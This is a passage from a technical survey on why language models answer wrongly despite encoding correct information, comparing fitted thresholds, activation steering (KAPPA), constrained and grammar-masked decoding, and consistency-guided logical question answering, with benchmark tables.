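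In the 4B model, the probe was right on 95.0% of questions and the model on 93.2%. The probe gave the right verdict on 63.4% of the 82 questions the model got wrong. These figures imply that replacing the model's answers with the probe's would correct about 52 wrong answers and make about 30 right answers wrong.

To test the third failure, the researchers needed a task where no candidate answer sounds more plausible than another. They described an ant moving across a grid, for example 3 units left and then 2 units up, and asked whether it ends at a given position. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500, so the position alone did not indicate whether it was the correct endpoint.

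Qwen3 0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the AUROC was 0.54 for the logit margin and 0.58 for the probe, so there was almost nothing to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.59 and the probe 0.70. Here the readout was a larger problem than in the logic task, and moving the threshold could have gained little. The 1.7B model's ranking was useful, with an AUROC of 0.80, and a fitted threshold raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

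A linear probe that scores near chance provides no direction to steer along. The model may still have computed the verdict, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

### Why steering is the wrong remedy for a bad threshold

As in the simplified triage model, adding a fixed vector αv to the final hidden state, just before the model computes its logits, changes the margin by the same amount, α(u · v), for every question. Steering at this point can therefore lower all the margins by 4.65, but it can't move a valid conclusion above an invalid one that the model ranked higher. It has the same effect on the verdicts as a new threshold, and it may also change the scores of other words. Steering at an earlier layer can change the ranking, but won't necessarily improve it.

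A new threshold does not change the hidden states, and it applies only where the program expects a YES or a NO, so it has no effect on other outputs, such as essays. Some commercial interfaces let users set the threshold from outside the model. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) does this with an option that adds a fixed amount to the logit of a chosen token. It adds 50 to the logits of both answer tokens, which forces the model to pick one of them, and subtracts the desired threshold from the logit of the positive token.

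Studies of steering should therefore compare their method with a fitted threshold. Valentino and colleagues' fixed steering direction for syllogisms largely pushed models towards "valid" or "invalid", so a threshold might have given some of the same gain without the losses on other tasks.

### Realigning knowledge and prediction

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, attribute wrong answers to misalignment instead and correct them by changing hidden states. Their method, KAPPA, uses two linear probes on the same hidden state h. A knowledge probe, trained on correct answers, gives each option a score for how likely it is to be right. A prediction probe gives each option a score for how likely the model is to choose it. Call the two sets of scores s_K and s_P, and let W_P be the weights of the prediction probe. KAPPA replaces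 h with

h′ = h + W_P (W_Pᵀ W_P)⁻¹ (α s_K − s_P)

This is the smallest change to h that makes the prediction scores equal to α times the knowledge scores.

Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, a prediction score and a knowledge score, with positive values meaning option A and negative values meaning option B. In the state (2, −1), the model is about to choose A although the knowledge probe indicates B. With α = 1, KAPPA changes the state to (−1, −1), and the prediction switches to B. Park and colleagues mostly used an α of 10 when they changed several layers and 30 when they changed one, which would give (−10, −1) or (−30, −1). These changes are much larger than needed to make the two scores agree on an option. Unlike ordinary steering, KAPPA makes a different change for every question.

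The table shows the version that changes six layers. TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions and BBQ-Age for stereotypes about age. Agreement is the share of questions on which the model chose the knowledge probe's answer.

| Model and test | Accuracy, before (%) | Accuracy, KAPPA (%) | Knowledge probe (%) | Agreement, before (%) | Agreement, KAPPA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 73.5 | 76.3 | 62.1 | 77.6 |
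| Llama 3.1 8B, BBQ-Age | 59.9 | 76.8 | 89.1 | 59.2 | 81.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 58.8 | 64.1 | 80.1 | 61.8 | 67.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 47.8 | 49.2 | 50.3 | 60.3 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3 14B, TruthfulQA | 71.6 | 77.7 | 85.8 | 76.0 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3 14B, GSM8K | 63.5 | 60.8 | 56.6 | 63.5 | 69.0 |

KAPPA's gains on TruthfulQA and BBQ-Age are large. On Llama, they far exceed those of ordinary steering with CAA, which reached 62.3% and 65.8%. A version of KAPPA that changes one layer also raised Qwen3 32B from 79.5% to 84.0% on TruthfulQA, so the method isn't limited to the smallest models.

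The last row shows that making a model more internally consistent can make it less accurate. KAPPA made the model's answers agree more often with the knowledge probe, but accuracy fell because the probe was less accurate than the model itself. The one-layer version raised agreement to 73.8% and lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 53.0%. The six-layer version also lowered Llama's accuracy on the social science part of MMLU from 74.0% to 70.5%. A developer could avoid some of this loss by using KAPPA only where the knowledge probe is clearly more accurate than the model on a separate set of questions.

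KAPPA had much less effect when the models answered in their own words. Accuracy for Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA and fell from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8K. The model's 91.6% on GSM8K without KAPPA is nearly twice its multiple-choice score, so letting it write out an answer helped far more than realigning its hidden states.

### Where the two accounts conflict

Both groups find information in the hidden states that the answers don't reflect, but they disagree about where the model loses it. In Villuri and colleagues' 4B model, the final readout was as good at separating valid from invalid conclusions as the best direction a probe could find. Park and colleagues report that the directions for knowledge and prediction are almost at right angles in late layers, and that the angle tends to be larger on benchmarks where the gap is larger.

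A large angle between the readout direction and the difference between valid and invalid states is weak evidence that the model reads out its state incorrectly. Villuri and colleagues found that the readout worked well even though the cosine between the two was at most 0.26, which is an angle of at least about 75 degrees.

Before measuring anything, Park and colleagues tried 32 prompt formats and kept the one where the model's choices were spread most evenly across the options. They also presented each question with its options in several orders. This removes most of the error that a preference for one letter would cause, so the gap they measured can't simply be the one that Villuri and colleagues repaired.

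However, a preference for one kind of answer could remain. On about half of the BBQ questions, the right choice is "undetermined", meaning that the text doesn't say. Llama chose this option only 13 to 27% of the time, while the knowledge probes chose it 38 to 51% of the time. The probes learned from labelled BBQ questions, so they may have partly learned how often that option is right. An adjustment that favoured "undetermined" wherever it appeared might produce part of KAPPA's gain. Neither group compared the two repairs on the same questions.

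Answers that rank worse than chance are better evidence against a pure threshold account. If the two invalid conclusions in the earlier example had margins of 5.2 and 4.9, and the valid ones 4.4 and 4.1, a threshold of 4.65 would get all four wrong. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found such reversals when models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. On newspaper articles, Qwen3 8B's ranking had an AUROC of about 0.24. Sixteen labelled examples often improved the ranking, whereas the four examples in the logic task mostly moved the threshold.

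Those models may not have computed the right verdict in the first place. Simple classifiers based on word counts did as well as the probes, and a probe trained on news articles ranked chat messages the wrong way round in the Gemma and Qwen models. Laubrock's second task gives more convincing evidence that a model can compute the right verdict and still answer wrongly. On statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes distinguished true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several models' answers didn't reflect this until the models were trained as assistants.

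*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports a gap between what probes recover from models and what the models answer, and the gap doesn't close with model size. Ding and Zhang gave models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters evidence that contradicts common sense, such as evidence that smoking prevents lung cancer. Probes recovered the answer the evidence supports at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' YES or NO was right 35.0 to 52.5% of the time. Ding and Zhang argue that blind answering can't explain these scores. But a model that gave the same answer to every question would score 47.5% with YES or 52.5% with NO, so a shifted threshold could explain some of the results, though not the 35.0%.

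Moving Qwen 2.5 7B's hidden state along one direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Replacing the last token's whole state near the end of the network with the state from a matching common-sense question corrected 57% of the 42 errors. That state almost determines the next word, so the replacement may have mostly copied the other question's answer.

Shifted thresholds and misread states both seem to occur. Checking the threshold first makes sense because it takes little effort and doesn't put the model's other abilities at risk.

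### A threshold from one task on another

A threshold fitted to one kind of question can fail on another. Suppose that on a second task, two valid conclusions have margins of 1.2 and 0.4, and two invalid ones have margins of −0.3 and −1.0. The model gets all four right with a threshold of zero, but with the threshold of 4.65 from the first task, it answers NO every time and gets only two right.

Even rewording the question can make a model answer wrongly when it has computed the right verdict. When Villuri and colleagues applied a threshold from one phrasing of the logic question to another phrasing, accuracy was 77 to 83% if the two phrasings produced similar margins, but 63 to 75% if the margins were about two standard deviations apart.

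Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) measured the problem in 12 models of up to 70 billion parameters in *RBCorr*. Their correction averages the log-probability of each answer option over about 100 questions with balanced answers, then subtracts that average on all later questions. On a reading test, it raised the accuracy of the base Llama 3.1 8B from 59.0% to 87.9%, but the instruction-tuned version gained only 2.1 points. They also tested whether a correction computed for one dataset, prompt or model worked on another, and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the benefit. Only 21.9% of transfers between datasets succeeded, and 10.4% of those between prompts or between models. On average, the transferred corrections changed accuracy by about 1 point or less, so most didn't help but did no harm either.

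The share of questions whose correct answer is YES matters too. If only 10% of conclusions were valid, a threshold at the median would still accept half of all conclusions, and at least 40% of the answers would be wrong.

Negation is the most important change of wording for logical consistency. When Villuri and colleagues negated the question, Qwen3 0.6B still usually answered YES, contradicting its answers to the original. It answered NO only 40 times, and 32 of those answers were wrong because they were about foils, for which YES was now correct. So the margins for the negated question seem to rank the conclusions the wrong way round. Moving the threshold would produce more NO answers and remove many of the contradictions, but most of the new answers would probably be wrong.

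## Forcing valid outputs during generation

A fitted threshold changes which of two answer words the model outputs. Constrained decoding also acts after the model has computed its scores, but it prevents some tokens from being chosen. Developers mostly use it to get output that other software can read, such as JSON, a text format made up of named fields. It can also enforce a logical rule if a program can tell which tokens would break the rule.

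### One token at a time

Constrained decoding repeats four steps for each token:

1. The model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. A parser reads the output so far and lists the tokens that could still lead to a valid output.
3. The program sets the probability of every other token to zero (masking).
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1, and picks a token.

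As *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out, this works with any model that writes one token at a time, provided the program can see the probabilities of all the tokens. If the allowed tokens have a total probability of α, the new probabilities are

q(t) = p(t) / α for allowed tokens, and 0 for the rest

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Yes", 0.3 to "No" and 0.2 to everything else, and the rule allows only "Yes" and "No". Then α is 0.8, and the probability of "Yes" rises to 0.625 and that of "No" to 0.375.

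A finished output always satisfies the rule, but one cut off by a length limit may not. For example, a JSON object is invalid without its closing brace.

For a given text, the model's layers compute the same hidden states and logits with or without the mask. A forced token does affect later hidden states, as any other token would, because it becomes part of the text the model processes next. But a model that accepts both a claim and its negation will do so again once the mask is removed.

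Unlike training and steering, masking is guaranteed to leave an output unchanged if it would have been valid anyway and the program always picks the most likely token. The mask allows every token in a valid output, so the program makes the same choice at each step.

### How masking distorts the choice

The parser checks whether a token can lead to a valid output, but not how likely the model is to produce one after that token. Suppose a model starts its output with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. Its continuations satisfy the rule 10% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. Without masking, 6% of all outputs would be valid and start with A, and 36% would be valid and start with B, so A should start 14% of valid outputs (6 / 42). But both tokens can lead to a valid output, so with masking the model still starts with A 60% of the time and is then forced into one of the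 few valid continuations.

The same thing can happen with a claim and its negation. Suppose a model judges both in one output, and the two answers must differ. Without this rule, it would accept the claim with probability 0.6 and, independently, the negation with probability 0.9. Masking leaves the first answer unchanged and forces the second to differ from it, so the model accepts the claim 60% of the time if the claim comes first, but only 10% of the time if the negation does. The correct share, which is the model's original probability of accepting the claim given that the answers differ, is about 14% in either order.

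"Correct" here means faithful to the model's own preferences among valid outputs, so if the claim is true, the distorted 60% would give more right answers than the faithful 14%.

To remove the distortion, a program would multiply each allowed token's probability by the chance that the model would go on to satisfy the rule. Computing that chance exactly means adding up every possible continuation, so the existing methods approximate it or work around it:

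- Rejection sampling generates outputs without a mask and throws away the invalid ones. In the example, 42% are valid, so it needs 2.4 attempts on average, but a strict rule could require thousands.
- ASAp and CARS remember which beginnings led to dead ends and make them less likely in later attempts.
- The Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) repeatedly revises a valid output. Its results always obey the rule and get closer to the correct distribution the longer it runs.
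- AWRS rejects individual tokens adaptively, and SMC steering develops several partial outputs at once and favours the promising ones.
- GeLaTo, Ctrl-G and P-GCD pair the language model with a simpler model for which the chance of satisfying the rule is easy to compute.
- SHIM, introduced by Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, trains a small program to estimate that chance from the parser's current state.
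- *GrammarRL* (2026) changes the model itself, by training it with the mask on and rewarding good complete outputs.

Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM on Mistral 7B with 14 grammars for short formulas. They measured how far each method's distribution was from the correct one, using KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The distance averaged 0.165 for plain masking and 0.038 for a simple version of SHIM, which was also slightly faster, at 2.5 seconds per output instead of 3.0. ASAp took 16.6 seconds and did worse than masking, with a distance of 0.351. However, the researchers stopped it after 100 samples per grammar, and it should improve with more. The test shows that SHIM is more faithful to the model, but it doesn't show whether SHIM is more accurate, because the researchers didn't check whether the formulas were right.

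### The dispute over lost accuracy

The argument about accuracy began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* by Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024). They gave five models reasoning and classification tasks, asked for a short explanation and an answer, and varied how strictly the reply had to follow a format. The strictest setting was JSON mode, which forces the output to be valid JSON. The table compares JSON mode with free text on school mathematics (GSM8K), joining the last letters of several words, and choosing a medical diagnosis from 49 diseases.

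| Model | Maths, text (%) | Maths, JSON mode (%) | Last letters, text (%) | Last letters, JSON mode (%) | Diagnosis, text (%) | Diagnosis, JSON mode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 29.9 | 56.7 | 1.8 | 44.1 | 51.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 47.8 | 65.4 | 0.7 | 41.6 | 84.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 65.4 | 70.1 | 7.6 | 12.0 | 22.6 |

Accuracy on reasoning tasks fell sharply because the model answered without first working through the problem. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 put the answer before the explanation in every one of its replies on the last-letter task. JSON mode helped on diagnosis, where the reply only has to name one item from a list.

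Llama's mathematics scores also suggest that the mask didn't cause the drop in accuracy. Llama scored 48.9% when it was prompted for JSON without enforcement and 65.4% in JSON mode, although some of the unenforced replies were malformed. Tam and colleagues later tested GPT-4o-mini with a stricter option that enforces the exact fields. With this option, the model scored 2.9 points lower on mathematics than it did with free text, and 3.0 points higher on last letters.

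*The Format Tax* (2026) supports this reading. Asking for structured output lowered accuracy on every open model tested, and masking invalid tokens lowered it only slightly further. Recent closed models were mostly unaffected.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, attribute the problem to the mask that blocks invalid tokens. A model likely to begin with "The answer is" may give an opening brace a probability of 0.01. If the mask forces the brace and then several more unlikely tokens, the model must continue a text it would hardly ever have written. They measure the distortion at each token as ln(1/α), where α is the total probability the model gave to the valid tokens. The distortion is 0.2 when α is 0.8 and 4.6 when α is 0.01.

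The proposed remedy is to let the model write a draft without the mask, then put that draft in the prompt and apply the mask to a second reply. On GSM8K, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0%. Averaged over six models and four datasets, accuracy rose from 32.9% to 43.5%.

However, a draft both makes the format more likely and gives the model room to work. In the paper's own example, the model was asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 in a JSON object with only an answer field. It wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, not x. With a draft, it correctly wrote 14. Without one, the model seems to have stopped partway through the problem because the format left no space to finish it.

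### Valid but wrong

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) studied models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. In the main experiment, three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters each answered 1,000 questions in five formats, for 15,000 replies. One format used a prompt requesting JSON, and another used a mask to force a JSON object containing only an answer.

The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of right answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Many of the right answers without the mask were in malformed JSON, which other software couldn't have used. The share of outputs that were both right and in valid JSON fell only slightly, from 12.0% to 11.0%. Wrong answers in valid JSON, which a format check can't catch, rose from 49.5% to 88.9% of outputs.

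The mask affected models of similar size differently. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, became more accurate, while the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B fell from 39.0% to 23.7%.

Ray's most striking result comes from 200 requests to schedule a meeting, given to Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The model got 91.5% of the meetings right with JSON requested in the prompt but 48.0% with the mask, although every output was valid in both cases. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

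Masking alone can't easily explain this. If the unmasked outputs were all valid, the mask had almost nothing to remove, so the two sets of answers should have been nearly identical. Something else probably differed. The mask may have enforced a stricter rule than the validity check, for example by fixing the order of the fields, or the two prompts may have been different.

### What happens when only the mask changes

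The most careful comparison is *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, October 2026). It used eleven open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, ten to solve problems and one to extract answers, and kept the prompt and expected format the same with and without the mask.

They also prove that, under these conditions, masking can't hurt. Suppose that after some fixed reasoning, the model gives the right answer a probability of p. Masking divides by α at every token, so the new probability is

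p / (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T) ≥ p

because no α exceeds 1. The proof assumes that the right answer obeys the rule, and it counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong.

This is compatible with the distortion described above. In the example with A and B, suppose the right answer is the valid output that starts with B. Masking raises its probability from 0.36 to 0.40, and removing the distortion as well would raise it to 0.86.

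Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of constraint. A format constraint fixes only the layout. A validity constraint also rules out impossible answers, and a reasoning constraint fixes part of the reasoning. The table shows their results on a task where the model joins the last letters of four names, so the validity constraint requires an answer of exactly four letters. In the first three columns, the model reasons freely and then gives its answer in JSON. In the last column, the reasoning must be in the JSON too.

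| Model | No mask (%) | Format constraint (%) | Format and validity (%) | Both, reasoning inside JSON (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 | 93.3 |

The format constraint alone barely helped these models, which already followed the format. The four-letter rule added as much as 17.4 points. In one case, a model's reasoning correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but its answer was "oya". The rule forced a fourth letter, and the answer became "oyaa". So the rule removed a contradiction between the model's reasoning and its answer. Other gains were less impressive, such as removing the spaces from "h e n e".

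A constraint can lower accuracy if it excludes the natural way of giving the right answer. In a test on film reviews, the prompt asked for "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask allowed only substitutes such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Qwen3.5 4B's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.8%. Forcing replies to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it also lowered the same model's accuracy by 6.6 points on a set of competition problems.

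Some of the reported benefits of masking depend on strict scoring. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on GSM8K when asked to reason in JSON without a mask and 86.7% with one, because almost none of its unmasked replies counted as valid JSON. Models often wrapped the JSON in code-block markers, which a developer could easily strip. Even with a mask, Qwen3.5 2B produced valid JSON on only 88.4% of the same problems, probably because many replies reached the length limit before the JSON was complete.

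Model size explains part of the disagreement between these studies, since recent closed models lose little accuracy when asked for a format. But it doesn't explain all of it, because models with 1.7 billion parameters did no worse under the mask in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. Differences in what each study held constant matter more. In Tam and colleagues' JSON mode and Ray's answer-only format, the mask came with a format that left less room for reasoning. A smaller experiment by Ray supports this explanation. Adding a reasoning field to the masked format raised accuracy from 26.8% to 36.5%, and applying the format only after the model had solved the problem raised it to 40.7%. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) also cites a causal analysis in which the output format had no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

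### Reasoning first, constraining later

Most of the same researchers had already proposed a way to let a model reason freely and still give a valid answer. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) introduced this method, In-Writing, in *Thinking Before Constraining* in January. The model writes without a mask until it produces a chosen trigger token. The mask then starts, and the model adds its answer as a short JSON object. This takes one call to the model and usually 5 to 20 extra tokens.

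The results depended heavily on what triggered the mask. One version started the mask at the first opening brace or at the token that marks the end of the reply, whichever came first. The other started it only at the end token. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Mask from the start (%) | Mask from first brace or end (%) | Mask from end only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 46.7 | 69.0 | 83.0 |
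| Qwen3 8B | 89.2 | 79.1 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 88.6 | 65.8 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 85.7 | 61.9 | 93.4 |

For the three Qwen models, starting the mask at a brace was worse than using it throughout. These models probably write braces in mathematical notation while reasoning, so the mask cut the reasoning short and forced an answer. Llama 3 8B scored 77.9% with either trigger, so it presumably didn't use braces that way.

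Waiting for the end token before turning on the mask wasn't always best. On a task about people swapping objects, Qwen3.5 2B scored 50.5% with In-Writing and 61.7% with the mask on from the start. The final output can also be valid JSON but contradict the reasoning before it. In one case, the model's reasoning ended with "The final answer is 0", but the JSON object that followed gave the answer as 30, and both were wrong.

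### Making answers obey a logical relation

All these constraints apply within a single output, but logical consistency also concerns separate answers, such as those to a claim and its negation. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that enforces consistency between those two answers. Like solver-based repair, it works on finished answers instead of masking tokens, but it can also query the model further before settling on an answer.

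The model has to say whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown, given some premises. If the conclusion is true, its negation must be false, and the other way round. If one is unknown, so is the other. The method proceeds as follows:

1. It asks about the conclusion and, separately, about its negation. If one is true and the other false, it accepts the answer.
2. If either answer is "unknown", it asks that question again and tells the model to keep "unknown" only if a specific fact is missing.
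3. If only one answer is still "unknown", the method works it out from the other.
4. If both are still "unknown", it asks two yes-or-no questions, whether the premises imply the conclusion and whether they imply its negation. One yes and one no settle the matter. Otherwise the answer stays "unknown".
5. If the model has called both true or both false, one more query asks it to choose.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 204 logic problems from the FOLIO collection. Both models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026. The last two columns show how many of the 69 undecidable problems the model correctly called unknown.

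| Model | Accuracy, one query (%) | Accuracy, new method (%) | Queries per problem | Unknowns right, before (%) | Unknowns right, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.7 | 68.1 | 4.36 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.2 | 49.0 | 4.91 | 81.2 | 69.6 |

Both models became more accurate, mainly because they had been answering "unknown" to problems that could be answered from the premises. Claude had done this on 73% of those problems.

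The published counts also put bounds on how many right answers the method made wrong. It changed 15 of GPT-5.2's answers for a net gain of 9 correct answers, so it made at most 3 right answers wrong. It changed 34 of Claude's answers for a net gain of 14. At least 8 of those changes replaced a correct "unknown" with a wrong answer, so the method corrected 22 to 24 answers and made 8 to 10 right answers wrong.

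It's less clear that the logical rule caused the improvement. The method uses four to five times as many queries, and Huang and colleagues didn't test other ways of using them, such as asking the same question five times and taking the most common answer. An earlier version with three related queries did no better than a single query on 500 other problems, so extra queries aren't enough by themselves. But in both of their worked examples, the model's first answer about the conclusion differed from its answer in the single-query test, although the question should have been the same. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

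They also told the models to answer without step-by-step reasoning, which kept the starting scores low. A program that always answered "unknown" would have scored 34%, not far below Claude's 42.2%. Reasoning before answering might have raised scores more than the extra queries did, as it did for GPT-5.4-mini in Gu and Chen's test.

The method guarantees consistency only within a single run. If a user asks about a claim today and its negation tomorrow, the program runs the method twice and could give conflicting answers, unless it stores the first answer and derives the second from it.

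The negation rule has no exceptions as long as the premises are consistent, unlike the rule that birds can fly. But the problems were written as logical formulas, which a program can negate by putting "NOT" in front. Ordinary sentences are harder, because a program can mistake statements that only conflict, such as "The soup is hot" and "The soup is cold", for negations of each other.
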